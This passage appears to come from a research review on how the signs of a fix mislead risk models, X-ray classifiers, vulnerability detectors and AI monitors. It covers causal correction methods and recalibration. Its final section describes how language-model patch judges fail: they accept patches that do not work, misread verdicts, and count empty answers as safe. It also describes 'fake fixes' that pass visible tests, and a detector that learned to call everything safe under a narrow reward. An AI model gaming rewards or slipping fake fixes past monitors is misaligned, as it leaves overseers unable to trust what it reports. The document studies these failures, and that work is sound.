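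Yang and colleagues compare the possible moments. A note that mentions a suspicion is closest to when doctors recognize the problem, but they may write it late or not at all. Test orders have clear times, though some are routine. Treatment usually comes later, and a diagnosis code may follow days after that. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing one of these moments before seeing any results, then repeating the analysis with plausible alternatives.

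They also warn that the drop in performance doesn't measure how much a model relies on clinicians' judgment, because the cut-off changes which patients and predictions count. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a system's answers on the same case at the same checkpoint, with the complete record and with less information. A tester could similarly score each patient at one moment with and without the orders. But deleting an order leaves a gap, which can also affect the score, as in the sepsis model that replaced missing results with −9,999.

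Any cut-off requires reliable timestamps. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) predicts deaths in intensive care using data from the first 48 hours. It had to leave out diagnosis codes because the database doesn't record when staff entered them. Its audit also found that an earlier version of the model had used total length of stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. For test results, the relevant time is when clinicians could see the result, which may be hours after they took the sample.

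### An order of work

A team that has only a trained model and a test set could proceed as follows:

1. Read the worst errors, meaning the highest-scoring cases without the hazard and the lowest-scoring cases with it. If there are too many, cluster them, and compare the words in any written reports.
2. List the signs that a fix could have left, and have people label them in cases both with and without the hazard.
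3. Run the four-cell test and report each cell separately, with its number of cases.
4. If the sign seems to raise or lower the score, edit some of the cases, with control edits, and ask a specialist to check the results.
5. If the inputs have reliable times, repeat the test with several cut-offs.

The second step is hardest when nobody recorded which cases were fixed. A rough detector can produce a shortlist if its threshold is low enough to miss few signs. The drain detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* used a threshold of 0.05 for this reason. People should then check every shortlisted case and a random sample of the rest, because automatic labels can be badly wrong. Pedersen and colleagues found this when they looked at a few films marked "no drain".

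Wrong labels tend to make a model look better than it is. Suppose it flags 60 percent of healthy lungs with a drain and 10 percent of those without. If a third of the films labelled "drain" don't have one, the measured rate for drained lungs drops to 43 percent. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of cases with recorded attributes to correct an attribute detector's probabilities, then audits the model with those probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. It tests this on attributes such as age, sex and X-ray view. A team with no record of fixes would first have to label some cases by hand, then check that the method also works for signs of a fix.

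If the test set contains no repaired cases, the team can create some by editing, but it should also collect a few dozen real ones before relying on the result.

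## Can causal methods make the model answer the right question?

A doctor who uses a risk score to decide on a treatment needs a prediction under intervention, meaning the patient's risk with the treatment or without it. But an ordinary model predicts the risk under current care. Causal methods try to estimate predictions under intervention from the same kind of records.

Statisticians write *Y*(1) for the outcome a case would have if someone took the action, and *Y*(0) for the outcome if nobody did. Only one of the two happens, so the records never contain the other. Let *A* be 1 if someone took the action and 0 if not, and let *X* be the model's other inputs. An ordinary model with treatment among its inputs estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = 0, *X*), the share of bad outcomes among similar cases that went untreated. A prediction under intervention estimates P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *X*), the share of bad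 outcomes if all similar cases went untreated. The two probabilities are equal if, among similar cases, the treated and untreated faced the same risk before treatment, but doctors rarely choose whom to treat in a way that makes this true.

The difference matters even when a model is accurate. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that correctly predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing lung tumours. A doctor might withhold radiotherapy from these patients, thinking they won't live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so these are the patients it helps most. Without it they would die even sooner, and the model's prediction would still look right.

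Non-causal prediction models are still useful for some purposes. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) argue that it is an overstatement to say any such model may be futile or harmful. Their reason is that these models aim to estimate the chance of an outcome, not the effect of changing it. For example, a hospital planning next month's beds needs only the risk under current care.

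### Four questions about later treatment

Treatment that begins after the prediction needs special handling because it can't be one of the model's inputs. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four questions a model might answer about such treatment. It illustrates them with data on 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. The table gives the ten-year risks for a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, which filters the blood through a machine.

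| Approach | What the model predicts | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Death, with or without a transplant | 43% |
| Composite | Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% |
| While untreated | Death before any transplant | 34% |
| Hypothetical | Death if nobody received transplants | 59–62% |

Patients can use the first figure to learn what to expect if hospitals keep allocating kidneys as they do now. The second helps policy makers plan dialysis services, since it implies that only 5 percent of such patients will be alive without a transplant after ten years. The third is useful when treatments are scarce, for example when a patient asks about the risk of dying on the waiting list for a liver. The fourth can help people decide whether to treat, as when a couple considering IVF wants to know their chance of a natural pregnancy.

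Only the hypothetical risk is a prediction under intervention. The other three hold only while treatment practice stays the same, so they go out of date if doctors use them to change whom they treat.

Researchers can also choose a question by accident. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models of death on dialysis. Five of the studies stopped following patients at transplant, which implies the hypothetical question, but none of them explained this. Another five didn't report how they had handled transplants. An analyst who counts every replaced bearing as a failure has likewise chosen the composite question without meaning to.

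The range of 59 to 62 percent comes from four ways of estimating the same risk. It doesn't account for the possibility that doctors chose transplant patients for reasons missing from the data. If they gave kidneys to people who were fitter in ways nobody recorded, the patients left on dialysis were sicker than their records indicated, and the estimate is too high.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with some illness, and doctors treated most of the severe cases but few of the mild ones.

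| Cases | Treated | Bad outcomes | Untreated | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 severe | 160 | 48 (30%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| 800 mild | 80 | 2.4 (3%) | 720 | 36 (5%) |
| All 1,000 | 240 | 50.4 (21%) | 760 | 56 (7.4%) |

The treatment cuts the risk by two fifths in both severe and less severe cases. Yet the treated patients did almost three times as badly as the untreated ones, because two thirds of them were severe cases, compared with about one in twenty of the untreated.

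A fair comparison needs the same mix of severe and mild cases in the treated and untreated groups. Doctors treated 80 percent of the severe cases, so each of those 160 patients represents 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, and together they represent all 200. Doctors treated 10 percent of the mild cases, so each of those 80 patients represents ten. If everyone were treated, 30 percent of the 200 severe cases and 3 percent of the 800 mild cases would have bad outcomes. That is 84 patients, a risk of 8.4 percent. The same calculation for the untreated group gives 100 + 40 = 140 bad outcomes, a risk of 14 percent.

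The method is called inverse probability weighting because each case's weight is one divided by the probability that a case like it would receive the care it did. Neither result matches the 10.6 percent risk under current care.

### What has to be true

The calculation works only if the records include every common cause of the fix and the outcome. If nobody recorded severity, the analyst has only the bottom row of the table, with risks of 21 and 7.4 percent. A harmful treatment that doctors gave at random would produce the same row, so the analyst can't tell from the data whether the treatment cuts risk by two fifths or nearly triples it.

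Partial records may not be enough either. If the records identify a random half of the severe cases, weighting gives a risk of about 18 percent with treatment and 11 percent without. The gap is smaller than before, but the treatment still looks harmful.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that this assumption can fail when decisions relied on a person's assessment that was never recorded in the data. Researchers therefore have to ask the decision makers what they based their decisions on. They can also calculate how much an unrecorded cause of a given strength would change the answer.

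Each kind of case must also include some that received the fix and some that did not. If doctors had treated all 200 severe cases, there would be no records of how severe cases fare without treatment. Doctors came close to doing this with the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

Even when every kind of case appears in both the treated and untreated groups, rare combinations of case type and treatment make the estimate unstable. In the example, 80 of the 240 treated patients are mild cases, and they carry four fifths of the treated group's weight, so the 240 patients provide only about as much information as 121 equally weighted ones.

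Finally, the action has to mean the same thing in the records as in the decision. If a log uses "maintenance" for both an oil change and a new gearbox, an average effect of maintenance won't help a manager who is considering only the oil change.

### Taking the effect from trials

A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance, which removes the link between severity and treatment. Few trials are large enough to support detailed risk models, but researchers can estimate the treatment's effect from trials and the rest of the model from ordinary records.

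Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, did this for ten-year cardiovascular risk using the records of 4 million people in the UK. In their example of a 65-year-old woman with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140, an ordinary model estimated her risk at 17.7 percent with blood pressure medication and 15.3 percent without, the same reversal as in the New Zealand model. When they fixed the drug's effect at a value from trials, the estimates became 12.8 percent with the drug and 17.3 percent without.

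However, this model goes wrong at the next visit. Suppose the woman takes the drug and her blood pressure falls to 120. The model now puts her risk on the drug at 11.1 percent, although its earlier prediction of 12.8 percent already included the drug's full benefit. It counts part of the benefit twice, once for the drug and again for the lower blood pressure. So even a model with the correct treatment effect can underestimate a treated patient's risk when the effect of a past fix shows up in her measurements. Sperrin and colleagues solve this by continuing to enter her blood pressure from before treatment.

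Their main checks assumed that the effects from trials were right for these patients. They also tried weighting instead, but so few people resembled those on the other treatment that the weights became extreme. In one analysis, 354,098 statin users provided as much information as about 2,655 equally weighted people. The estimated treatment effects were also in the wrong direction, which suggests that the records lacked some common causes of treatment and outcome. *Making predictions under interventions*, which uses the New Zealand data, found that different approaches gave different results, and nobody knows the true answer to judge them by.

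Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give some groups of doctors access to a model and withhold it from others, then compare how their patients do. Such a trial tests whether the model improves care, but checking the risks it predicts requires a trial that randomly assigns the treatment to individual patients.

### When the finished model lacks a common cause

Sometimes the training records include a common cause that the finished model can't use. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) gives the example of a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a worker listens to the allegations and decides whether to send an investigator. The county records the calls, but its software can't analyse a call in time to help with the decision. The researchers also wanted to keep race out of the model, although it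 may have influenced past decisions.

Developers often discard such information before training, then train models only on cases that received the action in question. In the worked example, discarding severity gives an untreated risk of 7.4 percent, about half the true 14 percent. More data doesn't fix this. In simulations, *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) found that ignoring the missing causes produced prediction intervals that contained the true outcome too often or too rarely at every sample size tested.

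Coston and colleagues train in two stages instead. The first model uses the full records, including severity, to learn the risk under the action for each kind of case. In the example, it learns that the risk is 50 percent for untreated severe cases and 5 percent for untreated mild ones. The researchers then apply it to everyone, treated or not, and train a second model to predict the first model's estimates from only the inputs that will be available in use. If there are no other inputs, the second model gives every patient the average over the 200 severe and 800 mild cases, which is 14 percent. It can't identify the severe cases, but its estimate is right for the group as a whole.

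This depends on the first model being accurate. Suppose it predicts a risk of 40 percent for untreated severe cases instead of 50, making the average 12 percent. The main version of the method therefore adds a correction. For each case that received the action, it subtracts the predicted risk from the actual outcome and divides the result by the probability that such a case would receive the action. The 40 untreated severe cases had four more bad outcomes than predicted, and severe cases had a 20 percent chance of going untreated. Dividing four by 0.2 adds 20 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients, which brings the average back to 14 percent.

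Statisticians call the corrected method doubly robust because it gives the right answer if either the predicted risks or the treatment probabilities are right. If both are slightly wrong, the extra error depends on the product of the two errors, which is usually small.

On more than 30,000 hotline calls, the usual method had a mean squared error of 0.290, compared with 0.249 for the two-stage method and 0.248 for the correction. But in simulations with one flexible type of model, the usual method did best when the missing causes had little influence.

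The hotline result also has two weaknesses. First, the researchers' error estimates assumed that the county's administrative data, the allegations and race together covered every common cause, which leaves out anything else a worker might have picked up from the call. Second, the outcome was whether a family would be offered services after an investigation. Predicting that partly means predicting what the agency would do, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean the model is better at finding children in danger.

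Later work extends the idea to text. In *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding*, Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025) consider a medical chatbot whose developers have full patient records for training, but which has only the patient's own description when in use. They had a language model write such descriptions from the records, then trained a second model to predict treatment effects from them. On two datasets with simulated outcomes, the error was about 40 and 35 percent lower than with the best method that learned from the text alone. Real patients may describe their symptoms quite differently from a language model.

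Collecting data on a missing cause may also be worthwhile. For sequences of decisions, *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) proposes a test of how much worse the decisions become without a given variable, and a way to choose which variables to collect on a limited budget.

### How often should a machine be serviced?

Maintenance records raise the same problem as medical ones. In *Prescriptive Maintenance with Causal Machine Learning*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) tried to find the cheapest service frequency for each machine. Frequent servicing costs money, but it reduces breakdowns and major overhauls. They used more than 4,000 real maintenance contracts, with details such as the machine's type, age and running hours.

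Each contract shows what happened at only one service frequency. The researchers therefore trained one neural network to generate outcomes at the other frequencies and a second to distinguish the generated outcomes from the real one. They then trained an ordinary network on the real and generated outcomes and, for each machine, chose the frequency with the lowest predicted total cost.

To score the schedules, they had to know what would have happened at every frequency, so they replaced the real breakdowns and overhauls with simulated ones.

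| Method | Average cost relative to the ideal schedule |
|---|---|
| Causal method, separate schedule for each machine | 1.07 |
| Ordinary network, separate schedule for each machine | 1.11 |
| Causal method, one schedule for all machines | 1.24 |

Adjusting for how mechanics had chosen service frequencies cut the excess cost from 11 to 7 percent. Giving each machine its own schedule made a bigger difference. When further simulations assigned the frequencies at random, the ordinary network did about as well as the causal method, as expected, because there was no bias to remove.

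These results probably show the method at its best, because the simulated breakdowns depended only on recorded characteristics, the service frequency and random noise. The assumption most likely to fail in a real workshop therefore held by design. In the earlier pump example, the faulty casting wasn't in the service log, so this method could not have adjusted for it.

A model may also be called causal without estimating the effect of maintenance. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents one built from the physical mechanisms by which a cutting machine fails. On synthetic data, it cut costs by 66.4 percent, compared with 70.8 percent for a standard method. It can indicate the likely mechanism behind a predicted failure, which helps a mechanic decide what to inspect, but it doesn't estimate how a service would change the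 risk of failure.

### Recognizing the hazard is a separate problem

van Geloven and colleagues point out in *The risks of risk assessment* that more computing power can't remove the bias from confounding. Nor can causal methods make up for a model that misreads an image. They can estimate the risk that a patient's lung will collapse again if a doctor removes the drain this afternoon. But that estimate depends on the state of the lung now, and an X-ray model that mistakes the tube for a collapse will report it wrongly.

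Erasing a drain from an X-ray is also a different intervention from removing it from the patient. Erasing it from the image should not change a good classifier's score. Removing the real drain may let the lung collapse again, so a good forecast of the risk of collapse may rise, and a model could respond correctly to one intervention but not the other.

In software, the two interventions are the same, because deleting a check from the code deletes it from the program. A tester can also run each version and observe both outcomes, which is impossible with a patient, so nobody needs weighting to find out what a patch does. A better estimate of what patches do on average also wouldn't let a vulnerability detector determine whether a particular patch works.

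## Can retraining or recalibration remove the error?

To stop a model from relying on chest drains, a developer has to supply information that ordinary training lacked. This could be better labels, such as an outline of the collapsed lung on each film, or a record of which films show a drain. A developer who can't retrain the model can still adjust its scores, but this also requires knowing which patients have a drain.

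### Outlining the collapsed lung

Rueckel and colleagues had medical students and radiologists trace the gap between the collapsed lung and the chest wall on training films. One part of their network learned to reproduce these outlines, and another gave the film an overall score. Nobody marked the tubes, so the method doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the tube as a shortcut, and it might also discourage shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

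The researchers compared two versions of the model on 3,062 films of patients lying down. The first was trained with outlines for 47 percent of its positive films, and the second with outlines for all of them. The table gives their AUROCs for detecting a pneumothorax on one side.

| Pneumothoraces tested | 47% outlined | All outlined |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| With a tube | 0.767 | 0.892 |
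| Without a tube | 0.601 | 0.831 |

The difference between treated and untreated patients shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. The hardest comparison was between undrained pneumothoraces and drained lungs with no pneumothorax. The first version could not tell them apart, and the second did significantly better, at least for air gaps wider than 1 centimetre. Drainage tubes still biased its scores for smaller pneumothoraces, possibly because some were too small to outline and so were left out of the training data.

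The outlines may not explain all of the improvement. The second version was also trained on films from more hospitals, and none of its positive labels came from software that reads reports. The first version had 2,349 outlined films, half as many as the second, yet its overall AUROC was lower than the 0.778 that an older network reached without any. Either the first version had too few outlines, or much of the improvement came from the better data.

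### Recalibrating a finished model

Tracing thousands of films takes a lot of expert time. Kina and Petersen instead leave the network as it is and correct its scores. In the earlier worked example, the scores started from 75 percent for films with a drain and 25 percent for films without one. The correction gives both groups the same starting point:

```
new score = (t/g)·r / [ (t/g)·r + ((1 − t)/(1 − g))·(1 − r) ]
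```

Here *r* is the original score, *g* is the share of collapsed lungs in the film's group during training, and *t* is the common starting point, say 50 percent. For the untreated patient with a visible line, *r* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.25. The first term is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the second is 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.4, so the new score is 0.8/1.2, or 67 percent. For the recovered patient, *r* is 0.6 and *g* is 0.75. The terms are 0.4 and 0.8, so the score drops to 33 percent, and the patient who needs treatment now ranks first.

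| Drain visible? | Line visible? | Original score | Corrected score | Corrected with the wrong drain label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 86% | 67% | 95% |
| yes | no | 60% | 33% | 82% |
| no | yes | 40% | 67% | 18% |
| no | no | 14% | 33% | 5% |

The corrected scores depend only on the line. In this example, the correction changes the AUROC from 1 to 0.67 on aligned films and from 0 to 0.67 on misaligned films. Another value of *t* would change the scores but not their order.

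The formula assumes that the original scores are calibrated within each group, but real scores may not be. Kina and Petersen therefore fit one correction curve for films with drains and another for films without, using validation films weighted so that collapsed and sound lungs count equally. They tried this on DenseNet, an ordinary image network, and on classifiers attached to two large pretrained medical image models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, which they left unchanged. The films came from CheXpert and from SIIM-ACR, a public collection with outlined pneumothoraces.

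| Model and films | Aligned AUROC, before and after | Misaligned AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.226 → 0.73 |
| DenseNet, SIIM-ACR | 0.991 → 0.893 | 0.496 → 0.731 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.893 → 0.757 | 0.568 → 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.898 → 0.730 | 0.642 → 0.893 |

Much of the 0.995 came from the drain, so the drop to 0.73 is not a loss of diagnostic skill, although it would look like one in an ordinary held-out test.

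The AUROCs for aligned and misaligned films were equal only for the first model. On SIIM-ACR, a drain still seems to raise the score. For the two pretrained models, the AUROC was much higher on misaligned films than on aligned ones, which suggests that the correction went too far and a drain now lowers the score.

Each test used only 100 films, and the drain labels for CheXpert came from another model. The greater practical difficulty is that the system uses a different curve for each group, so it must know whether each new patient has a drain. In the last column of the worked example, a drain detector mistakes a catheter for a drain on the untreated patient's film. The score falls from 40 to 18 percent, which leaves the patient worse off than with no correction. A hospital could avoid some of these mistakes by using the patient's record instead, if staff log drains promptly when they insert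 and remove them.

### Retraining with labelled drains

Kina and Petersen compared recalibration with several older methods that change the training. One trains a network twice and gives more weight the second time to films the first network got wrong, which here would mostly be misaligned films. Two others penalize the network if its internal features reveal whether a film shows a drain. A fourth keeps the features but retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of all four kinds of film.

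On CheXpert, the uncorrected DenseNet had a harmonic mean of aligned and misaligned AUROCs of 0.37. Retraining the last layer raised it to 0.56, and recalibration raised it to 0.73. Kina and Petersen's new penalty did better than the best older method that acts during training, which removes information about the drain from the features. The penalty grows with the difference between the average scores of films with and without drains, calculated separately for collapsed and sound lungs. In the worked example, it would bring the averages of 77 and 31 percent for collapsed lungs closer together. On SIIM-ACR, recalibration also beat an earlier method that, like Rueckel and colleagues', relies on marking where the disease is.

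That ranking may not hold elsewhere, because *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* reports good results from a combination of older techniques. In this April 2026 study, a clinician warned a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, that drains might mislead a pneumothorax classifier. With the clinician's agreement, the agent trained the drain detector mentioned earlier and used its labels to balance the NIH training films across the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax. The agent also penalized features that revealed the drain.

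The study's measure of dependence on drains, a partial correlation, fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that came from films with drains fell from 40 percent to 19 percent, close to the 16 percent expected if drains played no role. The AUROC on films without drains rose in all five test collections, for example from 0.70 to 0.90 on films from Nagoya, Japan.

Since a model supplied the drain labels, the remaining dependence may be higher than 0.07. The agent also made several changes at once, so the study can't show which of them helped. The finished model caught 68 percent of pneumothoraces in patients without a drain but only 55 percent in patients with one. According to the agent's user guide, nobody has validated the model for patients who already have a drain. The correction thus produced a better detector for new patients, but a hospital couldn't use it to check whether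 a drain is working.

### Letting an agent find the shortcut

In both of those studies, someone already suspected the drain. Fel and colleagues instead had Claude Opus 5.5 look for suspicious features inside a chest X-ray network, then used the features it found to correct a classifier. They made the task as hard as possible by training on 1,152 aligned films, half showing both a pneumothorax and a drain and half showing neither. The labels therefore did not favor the lung over the drain as evidence, and there were no misaligned films for a developer to give more weight.

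The researchers left the image network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output. Using the features Claude had rated most suspicious, they sorted films by whether they were likely to show a shortcut. The average difference between the two groups' outputs gave a direction, and they penalized the classifier during training for responding to changes along it. Several directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains vary in position or because Claude had also found other shortcuts, such as ECG leads.

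With ordinary training, accuracy on the films was 33 percent in the worst of the four groups. Training on a balanced set raised this to 56 percent, and several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded that. This is a large improvement, but 56 percent is still close to guessing on a yes-or-no question. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a model's result by 4 percentage points.

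The procedure also used some drain labels. Fel and colleagues calculated the directions from 600 films balanced using existing drain labels, and chose the settings that did best on labelled validation films. A team without drain labels could copy the search for suspicious features but would need another way to do these two steps.

### Training on vulnerable and patched code

Software developers have less trouble getting labels, because they can train on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. *PatchCon* (Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse, 2026) used 4,314 such pairs from the Linux kernel. Like other neural detectors, PatchCon turns each function into a list of numbers before classifying it, and two versions that differ by one line tend to get almost the same list. It therefore adds a penalty during training when a vulnerable function and a safe one have similar lists, and doubles the penalty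 when the safe one is the patched version of the same function. Training also makes the lists more similar for functions that have the same label.

The table compares PatchCon on 432 test pairs with CodeBERT, the model it builds on, and DELTA, the best of the rivals the researchers retrained. As before, the net score is the pair-correct rate minus the reversed rate.

| Detector | Pair-correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score |
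|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 4.9% | 87.5% | 6.3% | 1.4% | 3.5 |
| DELTA | 20.6% | 46.5% | 26.9% | 6.0% | 14.6 |
| PatchCon | 32.6% | 28.2% | 27.1% | 12.0% | 20.6 |

PatchCon flags both versions much less often than CodeBERT does, so the training made it respond to patches. But it reverses twice as many pairs as DELTA, so its lead is smaller on the net score than on the pair-correct rate.

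Leaving the patch pairs out of training cut the pair-correct rate to 7 percent. The rate also fell, to 17 percent, when Lu and colleagues quadrupled the penalty for patch pairs instead of doubling it. Some of PatchCon's lead came from reading more of each function, as it scored only 15.5 percent when limited to about as much code as DELTA reads. On functions of 20 lines or fewer, where the limit makes no difference, PatchCon was right on 36 percent of pairs and DELTA on 31 percent.

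The advantage may not carry over to new vulnerabilities. Many test pairs came from the same vulnerability reports as training pairs. PatchCon's pair-correct rate was 24 percent on pairs from reports absent from its training data, and 16 percent on 111 pairs from reports published more than a year after the newest one in the main dataset. Lu and colleagues note that the 16 percent was still the highest rate among the models they tested. But PatchCon got 18 of these 111 pairs right and reversed 12, while DELTA got 14 right and reversed only 2. DELTA therefore had the better net score, although the numbers are too small to rank the two with confidence.

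Training on patch pairs could also teach a detector to treat added checks as a sign of safety, as seemed to happen with the probes discussed earlier. Lu and colleagues did not test PatchCon on vulnerable functions with useless checks. In one pair they describe, the patch added a missing check after a request for memory, and PatchCon gave both versions a score above 0.99. In that case it did not treat the check as a sign of safety, but it also failed to detect that the check fixed the problem.

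### Rewarding the right explanation

When a detector has to explain its verdict, developers can use the explanation in training as well as the verdict. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model also received related code from elsewhere in the program. A wrong verdict loses 0.4 points and a correct one gains 0.4. A correct answer can receive another 0.2 for pointing to the relevant code and 0.4 for explaining the cause. For a patched function, full marks require explaining how the added code prevents the flaw. A second language model grades the answers, with access to the patch and the public description of the vulnerability.

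The explanations mattered in Li and colleagues' training. Rewarding only correct verdicts left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning, and rewarding it for naming the right type of flaw taught it to call everything safe. The pair-correct rate rose from 7.5 percent for the original model to 15.0 percent after ordinary training on worked explanations, then to 22.6 percent after reinforcement learning with the full reward. The grader seems reliable, since a manual check found one mistake in 400 judgments and another language model gave the finished system almost the same result.

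Most of the gain came from finding more vulnerabilities. The original model rarely reported flaws and labeled both versions safe in 88 percent of pairs. After training, it identified the target flaw in 28 percent of vulnerable functions, up from 9 percent, but also reported it in 12 percent of patched functions, up from 5 percent. The new model is better at distinguishing vulnerable functions from patched ones, but a programmer who ran it on repaired code would see more false alarms.

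### What a correction can throw away

Some of these methods make a model ignore the sign of a fix. For code, this would remove information the model needs, because the added check is what makes the function safe.

Blindness to a chest drain is often acceptable when the question is whether the lung is collapsed now, but it discards the patient's history, which can be useful evidence. Recalibration offers a compromise because a hospital can set a separate target *t* for its patients with drains and those without, equal to the share of collapsed lungs it finds in each group.

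In the invented ward described earlier, those shares were 20 percent with a drain and 8 percent without. With these targets, the formula gives the recovered patient a score of 11 percent and the untreated patient with a visible line 15 percent. The drain still raises the score, but no longer enough to put the recovered patient first. The hospital would need to measure the two shares by checking a sample of films, and repeat this when its treatment habits change. Kina and Petersen did not test this variant.

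Methods that remove information about the drain from a network's features make such adjustments harder, because another task might need that information. Fel and colleagues' penalty changes only the classifier, so the image network can still support a second output for whether a drain is present. A hospital could use that output to find patients who need a follow-up appointment, while the pneumothorax score is based on the lung.

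## Can an AI monitor tell whether a fix worked?

A monitor is a model or classifier that checks the output, code or behaviour of another system. Developers can use one to check a software patch or to see whether extra training has made a chatbot safer. In both cases, someone has just tried to fix the system, so signs of the fix are nearly always present. The monitor may mistake those signs for the original problem, overlook the fix, or approve a fix that does nothing.

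### Why people can't check every patch

The main reason to automate patch checking is volume. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database listed 40,009 new flaws in 2024, 38 percent more than the year before. AI systems have since become much better at finding flaws, and in 2026 they find them faster than people can repair them. Language models can also write patches, but someone has to check them. An expert can work out what caused the flaw and whether the patch addresses that cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes such reviews as usually reliable but too laborious for current backlogs.

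The usual alternative is to run the program. A tester tries an exploit, an input or program that takes advantage of the flaw, and then runs the project's own tests to see whether everything else still works. This also takes time to prepare. Wei and colleagues started with 1,000 known flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python programs and allowed up to two hours for each exploit, but got working exploit tests for only 230.

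They then had ten language models and three coding agents write one patch for each of the 230 flaws. The best repaired 53, or 23 percent. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

### Language models as patch judges

A language model can judge a patch by reading it instead of running tests. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 compare each patch with the project developers' own patch and decide whether it was a valid fix. The models' verdicts agreed with the test results 76 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the judge and on which model had written the patches. The researchers conclude that a model judge can replace testing where an approximate answer is enough.

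That conclusion seems too generous. Most of the patches failed the tests, so a judge that rejected every patch without reading it would have agreed with the tests 77 to 81 percent of the time.

We can also work out from the published counts which mistakes the judges made. For example, GPT-4.1 accepted 32 of its own patches, 43 passed the tests, and its judgments disagreed with the tests on about 43. If *x* patches were accepted and also passed the tests, then (32 − *x*) + (43 − *x*) = 43, so *x* is 16. The table adds up the results for patches by three models, and each count could be off by a few.

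| Judge | Working patches accepted | Failing patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45 of 139 (32%) | 48 of 546 (9%) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 60 of 139 (43%) | 71 of 546 (13%) |

The judges were more than three times as likely to accept a working patch as a failing one, so their verdicts are somewhat informative. But just over half of the patches they accepted didn't work. They also rejected more than half of the working patches, which suggests that this error was more common than Wei and colleagues describe. Wei and colleagues write that judges occasionally reject a valid patch, typically one that differs in form from the developers' version.

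In one case, a judge wrongly accepted a patch for Grafana, a program for displaying data, because the patch assembled the database login details more safely. The patched program didn't compile because the new code used a package it had never imported. The first attempt to run it revealed the mistake.

The choice of judge matters too. On a larger set of 1,000 patches, all by GPT-4.1, one judge accepted 160 and the other 254.

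A language model acting as a judge can make mistakes even when it only has to identify another model's conclusion. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave three language models analyses from 68 vulnerability detectors and asked only whether each analysis concluded that the code was vulnerable. For a typical detector, two of the judges matched the analysis's verdict 99.9 percent of the time. The third, gpt-oss-120b, matched it 96.8 percent of the time, and nearly all its errors were misreadings of "not vulnerable" as "vulnerable". Using this judge cut GPT-5.2's pair-correct rate from 11.1 to 6.4 percent.

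About two thirds of those errors concerned patched functions (450 of 728 for one detector, Qwen3.6-27B). This isn't evidence that patches in particular confused the judge, because about two thirds of that detector's "not vulnerable" verdicts were on patched functions, going by the study's other figures. A judge that misread such verdicts at random would have produced the same split. Patches could still confuse the judge if analyses of patched code often describe the flaw that the new check prevents and the judge takes that description for the conclusion.

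Cichoń and Dmitruk also report the opposite problem. Another judge, Grok 4.3, received 86 empty answers and classified all of them as "not vulnerable". A monitor that treats missing evidence as a sign that a fix worked will approve the fix whenever the system it checks fails to respond.

Some researchers try to prevent misreadings through the instructions they give the judge. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) use a judge to grade detectors' explanations. The judge receives the explanation along with the official description of the flaw, the programmer's note on the patch, and the lines the patch changed. When the detector examined patched code, the researchers warn the judge in its prompt not to let this material mislead it into thinking the flaw is still there. When the code was unpatched, they warn it not to assume that somebody has already fixed the flaw. The judge needs some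 such instruction because the description and the patch are the same in both cases.

As in the CORRECT method described earlier, reporting some other flaw in patched code doesn't count as a false alarm. These are sensible precautions, but the judge may not follow a warning in its prompt. The prompt also states that the patched code no longer contains the flaw. Nobody can tell a judge that about a new patch, because the developer is still trying to find out whether the flaw is gone.

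### Fake fixes

A monitor can also approve a patch that doesn't work. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) call a patch a "fake fix" if it passes the tests its author can see but leaves the cause of the flaw in place. To catch these patches, they wrote hidden "ghost tests", which try other ways of exploiting the same flaw and run only once, after the author submits the patch. They checked that correct patches pass the ghost tests and the unpatched code fails them.

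The researchers expect programmers who use a language model to produce more fake fixes, but so far they have reported only a pilot with eight PhD students. Nine of the 16 repairs made by hand passed the functional tests, and two of those nine were fake. Eight of the 16 repairs made with help from GPT-4o-mini passed, and none was fake. The pilot is much too small to show whether the researchers are right, and they plan a study with 60 participants.

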